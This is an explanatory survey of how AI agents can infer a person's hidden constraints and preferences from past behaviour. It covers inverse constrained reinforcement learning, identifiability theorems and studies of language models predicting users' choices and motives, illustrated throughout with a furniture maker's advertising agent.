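Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × R) over every option that the constraints C allow. The method takes the reward R as given, so a new constraint can affect the probabilities only by ruling out options, which shrinks Z(C) and makes the remaining options more likely. The best constraint to add is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the person did.

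Suppose the owner launches five campaigns, each for tables (B) or chairs (C) and none for benches (A). The value of exp(β × R) is 8 for benches and 1 each for tables and chairs. If she could have advertised benches, each choice she made had a 1 in 10 chance, and the whole sequence had a 1 in 100,000 chance. If she couldn't, each choice had a 1 in 2 chance, and the sequence had a 1 in 32 chance. The sequence is therefore 3,125 times as likely if something stopped her from advertising benches.

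That huge ratio depends on the 8. If she dislikes benches so much that their weight is 0.01, each choice has a chance of 1 in 2.01 and the sequence about 1 in 33. This fits almost as well as the constraint does, and a stronger dislike would close the remaining gap. More choices of the same kind would barely help, because she would have to make about 460 of them without choosing benches before they favoured the constraint by 10 to 1. But a single bench campaign would rule out a permanent ban.

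Scobee and Sastry's method needs a reward from another source, and their test with people shows one way to get it. They first used inverse reinforcement learning on people walking across an empty space, which gave them a reward for short routes. Sixteen volunteers walked across the same space to a fixed goal, going around an obstacle. Because the researchers already had the reward, they could attribute the detours to something in the way. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but it marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. An agent that had worked for the furniture maker since before she got busy could do the same, using her quiet months to learn what she likes.

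Even with the right reward, the constraint set that best fits the formula is always the one that forbids everything the person has not done. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, a penalty that grows with the size of the constraint set. Neither works well with very little data. In a simulated grid, with fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm could match the observed routes closely even though many of the constraints it added were false.

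The method also misses real constraints. In the same grid, the simulated travellers could not move diagonally up and to the left, but the method missed this because travellers heading for the goal would rarely have made that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry's method also infers a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so it would rule out a limit of 40 orders if the owner had once taken 43 because a friend was moving house.

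### Learning the limit and the preferences together

Often nobody can supply the reward, so the agent has to learn it along with the constraints. It then needs another way to tell whether a person avoided an option because of a constraint or a preference. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between people to do this. For example, drivers vary in how much they care about speed or scenery, but the same speed limits apply to all of them.

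In one simulation, two kinds of traveller crossed a six-by-six grid. One preferred grass and the other rocks, and neither could enter water. An algorithm received ten routes from each kind, mixed together without labels. It alternated between sorting the routes into groups, estimating each group's preferences, and adding forbidden squares that made the routes of all the groups more likely. It correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither kind of traveller had a reason to visit.

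If both kinds of traveller had hated getting wet, the algorithm would have drawn the same conclusion about the water. This is a smaller worry with a large and varied population, since furniture makers across the country are unlikely to all dislike claiming that a varnish is fireproof. An agent that compared many workshops might well discover advertising law this way, but it would not discover that one owner can fill at most 40 orders a week, or what she promised the shop down the road, because nobody else has those limits.

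For a limit that belongs to one person, the agent can compare the different things she does. Multi-task constraint learning looks for a single constraint that explains her behaviour across several tasks with different known rewards. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe it as two alternating steps. The learner first finds the most rewarding behaviour πₖ that its current constraint allows in each task k. It then chooses the constraint c that maximises

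Σₖ [ J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) ]

where πₖᴱ is what the expert did in task k and J(π, c) is the total penalty that behaviour π incurs under c. The new constraint falls most heavily on things the learner would have done and the expert did not. The learner then plans again under the new constraint, and so on.

Suppose the owner wants cash in January, publicity in May and new customers in November, but never takes more than 40 orders in any of those months. Her taste in products would explain this poorly, since the three aims call for different products. But the method works only if the stated rewards include everything she cares about, so a general dislike of being busy would still explain the limit. Yang and Sibai point out a related problem. When an expert departs from the expected behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety, the learner adds the places the expert avoided to its constraint, making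 the constraint too strict.

The method of Zhang and colleagues needs only examples of permitted behaviour. It first learns from them how actions lead to results. It then looks for a constraint under which each example would be the best choice among similar alternatives. It generates alternatives that would have earned more reward and, since the expert passed them up, treats them as evidence of what the constraint forbids. For the workshop, these would be weeks similar to the real ones but with 45 orders and a higher profit. In simulated robot tasks, the method learned safer behaviour from less data than earlier methods that also worked from recorded data. In its main version, however, the reward is known, so an unrecorded distaste would again be mistaken for part of the constraint.

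*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates how likely the experts would have been to visit each situation. It then learns to favour actions that earn reward in familiar situations or lead back to them. It doesn't try to recover the constraint, partly because different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. This approach may be enough for a robot whose surroundings stay the same. Such an agent would probably keep the furniture maker safe from late deliveries, but it would have no reason to act differently when she hired another joiner.

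### Changing the circumstances

Suppose the backlog clears and the owner restores the bench campaign. The agent puts the chance of this at 0.5 if she had been at capacity and 0.05 if she dislikes benches. It puts the chance at 0.1 if she wants unlimited growth, because an owner who had deleted her best campaign by mistake would probably have restored it within days. After the deletion, the probabilities of growth, capacity and dislike were 3/19, 8/19 and 8/19. Multiplying each by the matching chance of restoration gives 0.3/19, 4/19 and 0.4/19, and dividing these by their total gives updated probabilities of about 0.06, 0.85 and 0.09.

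The owner's decision to restore the campaign after the backlog cleared favours a capacity limit over dislike by ten to one. If the agent also counts "please pause" and treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, the probability of a capacity limit is 0.98. If the owner had left the campaign off, the agent would have learned less. The probability of dislike would have risen only to 0.53 from the same starting point, because even an owner with spare capacity might not get round to restoring a campaign.

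To test for a hidden constraint, the agent needs a change that affects the suspected limit and little else. If the backlog cleared just as the weather turned warm, the principal may have restored the bench campaign because people buy garden benches in summer. Comparing two warm months with different backlogs would be a better test.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much variation in the environment is enough to recover a person's rewards. They begin with a creature in a maze that always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y that lies on the way. An observer can find out which by moving the walls so that the routes to x and y separate. If the creature settles for y when x is eleven steps away and y only four, its choice also shows roughly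 how much it values each.

They prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment needs very few such changes. The experimenter has the subject choose between pairs of states, testing many pairs in each experiment, and repeats this with the winners until only the best state is left. A similar process finds the worst. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the subject is indifferent. With 64 states, six experiments find the best, at most six more find the worst, and another six estimate the values of the rest to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

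The theorem assumes that the subject always acts optimally, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the subject is not indifferent between all states. It also assumes that the experimenter sees what the subject would do in every state. Even then, the experimenter can learn the reward only up to its zero point and unit, which don't affect behaviour. Amin and Singh accept that complete control over the environment is unrealistic. They show that when the experimenter can choose only from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan. In simulated mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best of more than a thousand attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

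Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why a single environment is not enough for noisily rational people either. Let π(a | s) be the probability that she takes action a in situation s, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that this leads to situation s′. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one, and τ the randomness of her choices. Then for any function v at all, the reward

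f(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where the sum is over s′, produces exactly the behaviour observed. The observer is free to choose v, which gives the value of being in each situation. So the observer can't separate what she gets from an action now from what she expects it to lead to, as when an owner deletes benches either because she dislikes them or to make room for tables. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. Ten situations with three actions each have 30 rewards, but the probabilities of her actions supply only 20 independent numbers.

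A second environment can supply the rest. Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of behaviour identify the reward up to an added constant, provided that the same reward lies behind both and that the environments or the discount factors γ differ enough. They call a pair that differs enough "value-distinguishing". The condition is that

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = u(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

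can hold for all situations and actions only if w or u is constant, where γ̃ and T̃ belong to the second environment. Two identical environments fail the test, because any w and u that are equal satisfy the equation. Unlike Amin and Singh, Cao and colleagues recover the unit of reward as well, because they assume that the observer knows τ.

Both theorems assume that the observer knows how each environment works, including which actions are available. A hidden capacity limit breaks that assumption, so neither theorem guarantees that the furniture maker's agent will succeed. The agent will do best if it can see something that varies with the limit, such as the number of late deliveries. It also has to assume that her tastes stayed the same while the limit changed.

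A learner can arrange informative cases instead of waiting for circumstances to change. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes an algorithm that chooses where each demonstration should start and finish, so that the best route touches the part of the boundary that is most uncertain. In simulations and with a real robot arm, this located obstacles more accurately than choosing the start and finish at random. Pushing orders up to 41 to see what happens would treat a customer badly. An agent could instead show the owner a quote from another workshop, since an owner at capacity would consider it and one who dislikes benches would not.

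### Copying an action without its reason

When an owner's actions depend on something only she can see, it is dangerous for an agent to copy them, or repeat whatever worked for her, instead of inferring her goals and constraints.

Suppose half the weeks in the workshop are slack and half are busy, and only the owner knows which are which. A bench campaign earns £500 in a slack week but loses £700 in a busy one, mostly in refunds. The owner runs it only in slack weeks, so every bench campaign in the agent's records earned £500. If the agent concluded that bench campaigns earn £500 and ran one every week, it would lose £100 a week on average.

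Zhang and Zavlanos (2020), in *Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information*, describe this error as confusing two averages. E[r | a], here £500, is the average recorded reward when the demonstrator took action a, while E[r | do(a)], here −£100, is the average reward from taking action a whatever the context. They differ because the demonstrator used the context to decide when to act. A learner may lack the context because its robot has fewer sensors, or because the demonstrator must keep it confidential, as with patients' medical profiles.

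The agent can't calculate the second average from records that omit the context, but it can put bounds on it. If it knows that a bench campaign never earns more than £500 or loses more than £1,000 in a week, it can work out that running one every week would bring in between −£250 and £500 on average. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, because the owner never ran the campaign in a busy week. Zhang and Zavlanos give a learner bounds like these before it experiments, so that it spends less time on poor options.

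Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, distinguish hidden factors that the expert can see from those that nobody can. In their example, an airline's experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the data leaves out. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know at the time, then shift the actual prices. An imitator that sees only the prices will mistake some of those shifts for decisions, and the paper shows that straightforward copying can then perform arbitrarily worse than the expert. The same could happen in the workshop if an advertising platform spent more or less than the budget the owner had set and the log recorded only the spending.

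One remedy is to predict today's action from records old enough to be unrelated to today's random disturbance. This method assumes that disturbances fade after a known number of steps and add to what the expert intended. The learner then has the best available guess at what the expert would do given the history, but it still can't identify what she knew. In the workshop, it could learn that she tends to delete adverts after several weeks of heavy orders, but it would go on deleting them even after she had doubled the size of the workshop.

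### When a learned limit no longer applies

A learned constraint can mislead an agent even when the principal had no distaste and no hidden context. For example, a driver who has never hit a tree has also never been a metre from one at full speed. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) ask which of these two situations a learner will treat as forbidden. The failure set contains the situations in which the crash has happened. The backward reachable tube contains every situation from which a crash is unavoidable, so it includes the failure set and is usually larger.

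They prove that an expert who avoids the failure set behaves exactly like one who avoids the whole tube. Someone in the tube is certain to fail, so an expert who never fails can never have entered it. Anyone who stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. A learner therefore can't tell from safe demonstrations which of the two the expert meant to avoid. They also prove that an ideal learner will mark the whole tube as forbidden if the demonstrations cover every situation outside it. Demonstrations from many tasks make that condition easier to meet.

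The size of the tube depends on what the demonstrator can do. In a simulation with about 200 tasks, Qadri and colleagues learned constraints from two cars avoiding the same circular obstacle. One car could steer and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. The forbidden region learned from this nimble car nearly matched the obstacle, while the one learned from the sluggish car was larger. If the nimble car used the sluggish car's constraint, it would keep further away than necessary. A sluggish car could safely use a constraint learned from a very nimble one, because it would be avoiding the obstacle itself and could work out its own braking distance.

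Suppose the furniture maker promises delivery within three weeks and can build 40 orders a week. Any backlog above 120 makes a late delivery certain. To avoid one, she stops advertising before the backlog gets that high, and her agent learns never to let it pass 120. If she hires joiners and can build 60 a week, a backlog of 180 is safe, and the agent's rule loses her sales. If a joiner leaves and she can build only 30, lateness becomes certain above 90, and the rule allows too many orders. The cars in the analysis by Qadri and colleagues don't make this second mistake because they plan with full knowledge of what they can do, which an agent that has learned only the number 120 lacks.

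Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a separate constraint under each of several conditions and keeping only what all of them forbid. The result should be closer to the failure itself. They also suggest describing the constraint in terms that don't depend on what the demonstrator can do. In the workshop, that would mean dividing the backlog by the number of orders she can build in a week, so that the limit is three weeks however many joiners she has.

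## How well current models infer goals from past behaviour

Researchers have mostly tried constraint inference on simulated robots and cars. Language models work less formally, reading a record of what someone did and then predicting their next choice or describing what the person seems to want. Recent studies have measured how well this works with real people.

### Showing compared with telling

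In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, 267 American adults conveyed their attitudes to risk to an AI agent in two ways. Each person first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries with stated prizes and odds. With those choices still in view, they then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They had a reason to write good instructions because they could win a bonus from a lottery that an agent had picked. Finally, they made 13 more choices themselves, between new pairs of lotteries. The researchers gave one Claude Opus 4.5 agent each person's first 13 choices and another that person's instructions, then counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted.

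The agent that saw the choices was right 74% of the time, and the one that read the instructions was right 71% of the time. The gap is about one extra correct prediction for every two or three people. It looks larger relative to the 65% scored by an agent with no information about the person, since the choices added nine points to that baseline and the instructions added six. A standard economic model of risk attitudes, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, which is not significantly different from 74%. Claude therefore used the choices about as well as an established method, and newer models may not do much better on this task.

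Two hard choices were enough to match the written instructions, whether they were between closely matched lotteries or between lotteries designed to expose common departures from standard theory. Two choices in which one lottery was clearly better brought the agent only to 68%. Nearly everyone answers those the same way, so the agent can learn little about any one person from them.

The participants' instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's 13 choices, an agent that read only those instructions scored 73%. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'. Showing their choices instead of writing instructions helped most for participants whose choices departed furthest from standard theory, perhaps because they had more to explain.

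Results varied considerably from person to person. Learning from choices worked better for 46% of people and following instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. When the researchers asked people to pick one of the two agents, 56% of those for whom one worked better picked that one, which is not significantly better than chance. An owner may therefore be wrong about which kind of agent would represent her better.

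The researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4 and got similar main results, but the models differed when the two kinds of information pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions in 67% of these conflicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 49%. The furniture maker's instruction to increase sales conflicts with her deletion of the bench campaign, so what her agent infers she wants could depend on which model it runs on.

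Both lotteries were always open to the participants, and the agents knew the odds. The agents only had to infer a preference, so they could safely treat every choice as evidence of it. The furniture maker's agent has a harder problem because it doesn't know which options she had.

### From an action to a lasting aim

A choice between lotteries also has a narrow purpose. Most of what a principal does serves some larger task, which may be part of a project, and the project may serve an aim she has had for years. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built a system that works up through a hierarchy of this kind. The top level consists of what psychologists call strivings, which are pursuits a person keeps returning to in different parts of her life. The table shows a similar hierarchy for the workshop.

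| Level | One explanation | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Action | She deleted the bench campaign | None, if the log is accurate |
| Task | She wants to stop bench orders | She wants to replace a faulty advert |
| Project | She is clearing a backlog | She is moving the business into tables |
| Lasting aim | She wants to be known for keeping her promises | She wants to sell the business at a good price |

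Each step up from task to project to aim adds possible explanations, because the same task or project can serve several purposes. An owner might clear a backlog to protect her reputation, to make the books look tidy for a buyer, or to get her weekends back. Uncertainty also compounds. If the agent is 90% sure of the task, 70% sure of the project if it has the task right, and 50% sure of the aim if it has the project right, it is only about 32% sure of the whole explanation. Evidence gets scarcer too, since the agent may see a hundred tasks in a month but only one or two projects, and no single event on a screen shows that a lasting aim has been achieved.

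Current systems do well on the lower levels of abstraction. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) label each recorded action with the input, its effect on the screen, the method it belongs to and the outcome the user wanted. These labels can show that a blind user who presses Tab six times and a sighted user who points with a mouse are trying to reach the same button. On 2,342 actions, the automatic labels agreed with human ones between 77.3% and 87.3% of the time, depending on the kind of label. The highest level is the outcome of a task, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF, so the labels don't cover why the user wanted the PDF.

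Real work also mixes several tasks. In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut up recordings of people at work, shuffled together pieces from as many as 15 sessions, and had their system sort the pieces back into tasks. The sorting scored 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Mixed tasks from one person's afternoon may be harder to sort than pieces of unrelated sessions. On the original 38 recordings, the system identified the assigned task in 36 according to one AI judge and 34 according to another.

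The system was less reliable at describing how people carried out their tasks. The first judge accepted 74.9% of its descriptions of individual steps, compared with 30.3% for an earlier summarising method. The second judge accepted 87.8% and 68.6%, respectively.

### Predicting what someone will do next

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used phone records from 90 people, who typed short descriptions of what they were doing when they switched apps. These supplied 13,149 intentions, such as ordering a particular coffee. Language models generated another 59,362 for training, but every test used the real users' records.

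In the first test, models had to divide a stream of taps into separate intentions and describe each one. A small model, Deepseek-7B, placed 6% of the divisions correctly before training on the benchmark and all of them afterwards. The perfect score may be partly due to the way people gave their statements, because a switch between apps is easy to see. Describing the intentions was harder. With training, the similarity between the model's description and the user's own rose from 0.19 to 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best commercial model tested, which did not have this training, scored 0.32. Yan and colleagues examined 100 correctly divided records and found that most of the low scores came from descriptions that were too general or left out details.

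The second test was to predict the next intention. After training, the best model, a version of Llama, chose the right category 54.2% of the time, up from 37.8%. Qwen-2.5-7B got 50% from a history of intentions but 8.5% from a history of taps, even though the researchers had retrained it for the longer tap histories. Working out what the taps were for evidently made prediction much easier.

Agents finished fewer tasks when they acted on a wrong guess about the user's next intention. The best system that both predicted the intention and acted on it finished 22.7% of tasks in a simulated phone. The same agent finished 47.6% when Yan and colleagues gave it the real intention. The models are now old, and newer ones would probably score higher throughout. The study did not ask phone users whether they would have wanted the help.

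*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the trading histories of 2,000 cryptocurrency wallets on a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay out if an event happens. In one test, models predicted which side of a question a wallet would end up backing. GPT-5.4 did best and scored 73.20%, compared with 53.13% for a baseline with no history. In the other test, models predicted whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale. GPT-5.4 again did best and scored 75.38%, compared with 52.85% for the baseline.

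Different kinds of memory worked best in the two tests. A written profile of the wallet's habits was best for predicting which side it would back. For single trades, GPT-5.4 did better when given the recent trades than when given a profile, which lowered its score to 69.11%. The furniture maker's agent might likewise use a short description of her tastes to plan a season, but reread the last few weeks of her messages before deciding what to run on Monday.

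### Inferring motives

A General User Model is a list of statements about a person, each with a level of confidence, that a language model writes and revises based on the person's computer use. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built such models for 18 people from each person's last 200 emails, then had each person judge ten of the statements. People accepted 76.15% of the statements on average, and all of those with the highest confidence.

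Shaikh and colleagues checked the confidence levels with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and their system scored 0.17. Giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18, so varying the confidence improved the score only slightly, partly because the system was too cautious. A simpler version that never looked back at earlier emails was about as accurate, at 74.41%, but accuracy is a limited measure because a system can achieve it by making obvious statements.

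Some of the errors came from treating everything in the inbox as evidence about its owner. The system inferred with fairly high confidence one person's interests from a phishing email. An agent that reads the furniture maker's mail would have to separate what she wrote from what salesmen wrote to her.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer a user's motives instead of facts about them. A language model first describes what the user did, based on screenshots. A second model groups each day's observations by looking for repeated patterns and conflicts, then proposes a motive behind each group. The same observation can support several motives. The model then groups the daily conclusions in the same way to find those that hold across days. In one example, a General User Model recorded that someone used a website with a work timer, while the new method inferred that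 she turned to such tools after work had piled up and that they did not always get her working.

Nine people let the system record their screens for at least four days and gave 174 ratings of statements from the new method and the older General User Model. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new method scored 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, and the General User Model scored −0.37. For accuracy, the new method scored 1.30 and the General User Model scored 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily miss a real loss of accuracy.

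The inferred motives also seemed useful. Twelve other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for tasks they were working on. Half of the proposals drew on inferred motives and half only on facts about the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 out of 7 for immediate usefulness, but those based on motives scored higher for meeting underlying needs (4.60 compared with 3.84). For a report on AI and social media, the agent offered an outline when it used only facts about the task. When it used motives, it offered to divide the work into small pieces with breaks, because it had inferred that the writer switched between websites when she felt unsure.

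The method can also infer too much from behaviour. It inferred that one man's cooking with friends was a problem for his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't consider it a problem. Another participant found that several conclusions described only her behaviour during spring break, when the recording took place.

Tempo, a system built by Sapkota and colleagues, infers a user's goals up to the level of life goals and lets her correct what it finds. Before recording starts, she answers twelve questions about her roles, routines, sources of stress and priorities. Tempo then infers operations, actions, activities and strivings from screenshots. She can reword, remove, merge or move these conclusions, and Tempo must keep her changes in later rounds. Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated the accuracy of the strivings it had inferred without their corrections.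 They gave 80% of these strivings a positive score.

Two simpler versions, one without the questionnaire and one without the questionnaire or the ladder, each scored 79%. The full system did better on other measures. With the questionnaire, people said that 87% of the strivings reflected their priorities, compared with 73% without it. The ladder made the whole set more representative of what mattered to them. Asking people only whether the strivings were accurate would not have shown either gain.

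Participants often knew that a striving was wrong but couldn't say what should replace it, and one wanted the system to suggest alternatives. People had the same difficulty when they wrote instructions about lotteries. An agent may learn more by offering its principal two or three explanations than by asking her for one.

### What counts as a right answer

These studies measure success in three ways, so their percentages are not comparable.

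| What counts as correct | Studies |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the person's next choice | The lottery experiment, Yang and colleagues |
| The model's answer matches a label | Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues |
| The person agrees with a statement about herself | Shaikh and colleagues, Sapkota and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues |

A model can predict someone's behaviour correctly while inferring the wrong goal. For example, a person who would lose money in a drought might insure against it by buying shares that pay out if one occurs. The prediction-market benchmark would record her as backing a drought, and a model that predicted her purchase would be scored as correct even if it concluded that she expected one. Yang and colleagues therefore describe their labels as revealed behaviour, not private beliefs.

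Labels let the researcher fix the answer in advance, but only at one level of the ladder. "Delete the bench campaign" would be a perfect label for what the owner did, but her agent could not infer from it why she did it. The phone users wrote their own labels and may have left out motives they found embarrassing or had not noticed.

A person's agreement is an imperfect test of an inferred motive, though it seems the most direct one. People readily accept vague descriptions of their character as uniquely true of them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, and they like to be flattered. Sapkota and colleagues saw several participants accept strivings without looking at the evidence, because the system had said something they found validating. Some participants also changed their behaviour because they were being recorded. One worked harder than usual, and another blocked WhatsApp for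 the week. A system could then infer the goals they wanted to appear to have, and they might well agree with it.

Suppose the furniture maker would agree with a correct account of her motives 95% of the time and with a flattering but wrong one 75% of the time. If an agent was 50% sure of its account beforehand, it would be only 56% sure after she agreed. If she disagreed, its confidence would fall to 17%, so it would learn more from her objections than from her agreement. A stricter test would mix in statements the agent had inferred from someone else's records and check whether she could pick out the ones inferred from hers.

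The three tests would be more convincing together. If an inferred aim predicts what the owner does in unfamiliar conditions, and she prefers it to plausible alternatives without knowing which one the agent favours, the agent has stronger evidence for it than any one of these studies could provide. It would still be hard to distinguish between two aims that have so far implied the same actions.

### Constraints in these tests

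Mistaking a limit for a preference barely lowers a model's scores on any of these measures as long as the limit stays the same throughout the study. Yang and colleagues note that the size of a trade can depend on fees, how easily the shares sell and the trader's other holdings, which the records don't fully show. The models could learn the effects of these limits without identifying any of them.

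The statements about motives make it easier to see where the General User Model might have mistaken a constraint for a preference. From emails showing that one participant occasionally ordered food for delivery, it inferred that she valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. Someone who had no car, or whose shift ended after the shops closed, could have had the same emails. The spring-break error is similar, because the system mistook one week's unusual circumstances for a lasting trait.

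Recordings of computer use usually show the path someone took and not the alternatives they passed over, so Jiang and colleagues left choices between alternatives out of their task models. Inferring constraints requires knowing those alternatives, because the evidence for a constraint is an attractive option that the person never takes.

Tempo's questionnaire comes closest to showing that knowing about constraints helps. It included questions about demands on people's time and energy, so it could reveal duties, such as caring for a relative, that screenshots might never show. The answers made the inferred strivings fit people's priorities better. But the questionnaire also covered those priorities directly, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from learning about constraints. The answers also led to some confident mistakes, when Tempo gave them too much weight and read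 them into mundane actions.

Researchers could adapt the lottery experiment to isolate a constraint. They could privately forbid half the participants from choosing any lottery that might pay nothing, and keep the rule out of the agents' data. Before the 13 new choices, they would lift the rule and tell the agents that any earlier restrictions had ended. An agent that had inferred a dislike of risk would keep predicting cautious choices, while one that suspected a rule would expect some participants to take more risks. Researchers could use the participants who never had the rule to check whether the second agent inferred rules even where there were none.

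None of these studies changed a known limit in this way. Their results give good reason to think a current model could learn the furniture maker's habits from a few weeks of records and predict much of what she would do over the next few. They provide almost no evidence about whether it would still predict her correctly after she hired another joiner.

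## Whether behaviour can reveal true preferences

A model can predict what the furniture maker will do next and still be wrong about what she wants, for three separate reasons. Many goals fit the same behaviour, even if she never makes a mistake. If she does make mistakes, her behaviour alone cannot show which actions were mistakes. And even if the model correctly identifies what she pursues, that may differ from what she would want on reflection, or from what is good for her.

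People often confuse three limits on what behaviour can reveal about a principal's preferences, but these limits have different remedies. If the principal makes no mistakes, watching her in more varied circumstances can narrow down her possible goals. If she does make mistakes, the agent can't separate them from her goals without assuming something about how she makes decisions. Observation alone also can't establish whether what she pursues is good for her.

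### One pattern of behaviour, many goals

Ng and Russell's simplest example of the ambiguity is a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out the test they used. Suppose a person always takes action 1. The table P₁ holds the chances that this action takes her from each situation to each other situation, and Pₐ holds the chances for an alternative action a. R lists the reward in each situation, and γ is again the weight she gives to the next period. Her behaviour is optimal if, for every alternative a,

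(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each situation if she carries on as she is. The inequality therefore requires her usual action to lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those the alternative leads to. If R is zero, the left side is zero whatever she does, so all behaviour passes.

Besides using the widest-margin rule, Ng and Russell penalised large rewards, which favours explanations in which the person cares about only a few things. Neither rule is guaranteed to find the right reward.

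The zero reward is a striking but slightly misleading example. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a constant reward can't explain the behaviour in some models of decision-making. Under the Boltzmann model, for instance, an owner who cared about nothing would keep campaigns as often as she deleted them, so consistent deletions are evidence against a zero reward. Subtler ambiguities remain, such as how much of an action's value is immediate and how much comes from what it leads to.

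Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward partially identifiable when even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set of possible rewards. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the agent will use the reward for. If rewards that would produce the same data always lead to the same result, such as the same best advertising plan, the agent doesn't need to know which of them is right.

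For example, an owner who can fill only 40 orders and one who dislikes each order as much as losing £30 both want 40 orders in an ordinary week. An agent that plans only ordinary weeks can ignore the difference. If the workshop gains room for ten more orders, the right plan is 50 orders for the first owner and 40 for the second, and the agent has to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) study this choice in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* and propose a kind of average over the best plans under each reward function that fits the observed behaviour. An average is a sensible compromise between 40 orders and 50, but a bad one between advertising benches and never advertising them because of a promise to a local shop, since half a campaign still breaks the promise.

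### Goals and mistakes

The discussion so far has assumed that the observer knows how the person turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

1. A person's behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward. In symbols, π = p(R), where the planner p contains all her reasoning, biases and forgetfulness.
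2. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and has to infer both p and R from it.
3. Very different pairs of planner and reward produce exactly the same behaviour.
4. A preference for simple explanations does not favour the right pair.
5. So the observer can't find the reward without assumptions that come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

A critic might reject the first premise, arguing that people act partly from habit and have no single reward function. If so, the observer's task would be harder, because there would be no R to find. In the second premise, Armstrong and Mindermann generously assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data could not help.

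They prove the third premise by constructing three pairs, which the table applies to the furniture maker.

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about her | How an agent would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, including her typing errors | Do exactly as she would |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does what she least wants | Restore the bench campaign and ignore "please pause" |
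| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts by rote | Anything would do |

These three pairs give the same prediction in every circumstance, so no observation can change their relative probabilities. The earlier explanations, a capacity limit and a dislike of benches, were easier to separate because they led to different predictions once the backlog cleared.

Ordinary behaviour can also fit different goals, even if we don't suppose that the person is anti-rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player holds a full house and can lose only if her opponent has four tens. She calls. If she wants money, she is relying on the odds, which favour her. If she wants to flatter her opponent by losing to him, she is relying on his confident manner, which suggests that he has the tens. These goals are exact opposites, but either could explain the call. Similarly, a furniture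 maker who halves the price of benches may want profit and expect a rush of buyers, or may want her neighbours to have cheap benches and expect a loss.

People usually resolve such puzzles by preferring the simpler explanation, so the fourth premise is the surprising one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward generates the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three pairs in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are close to the minimum length.

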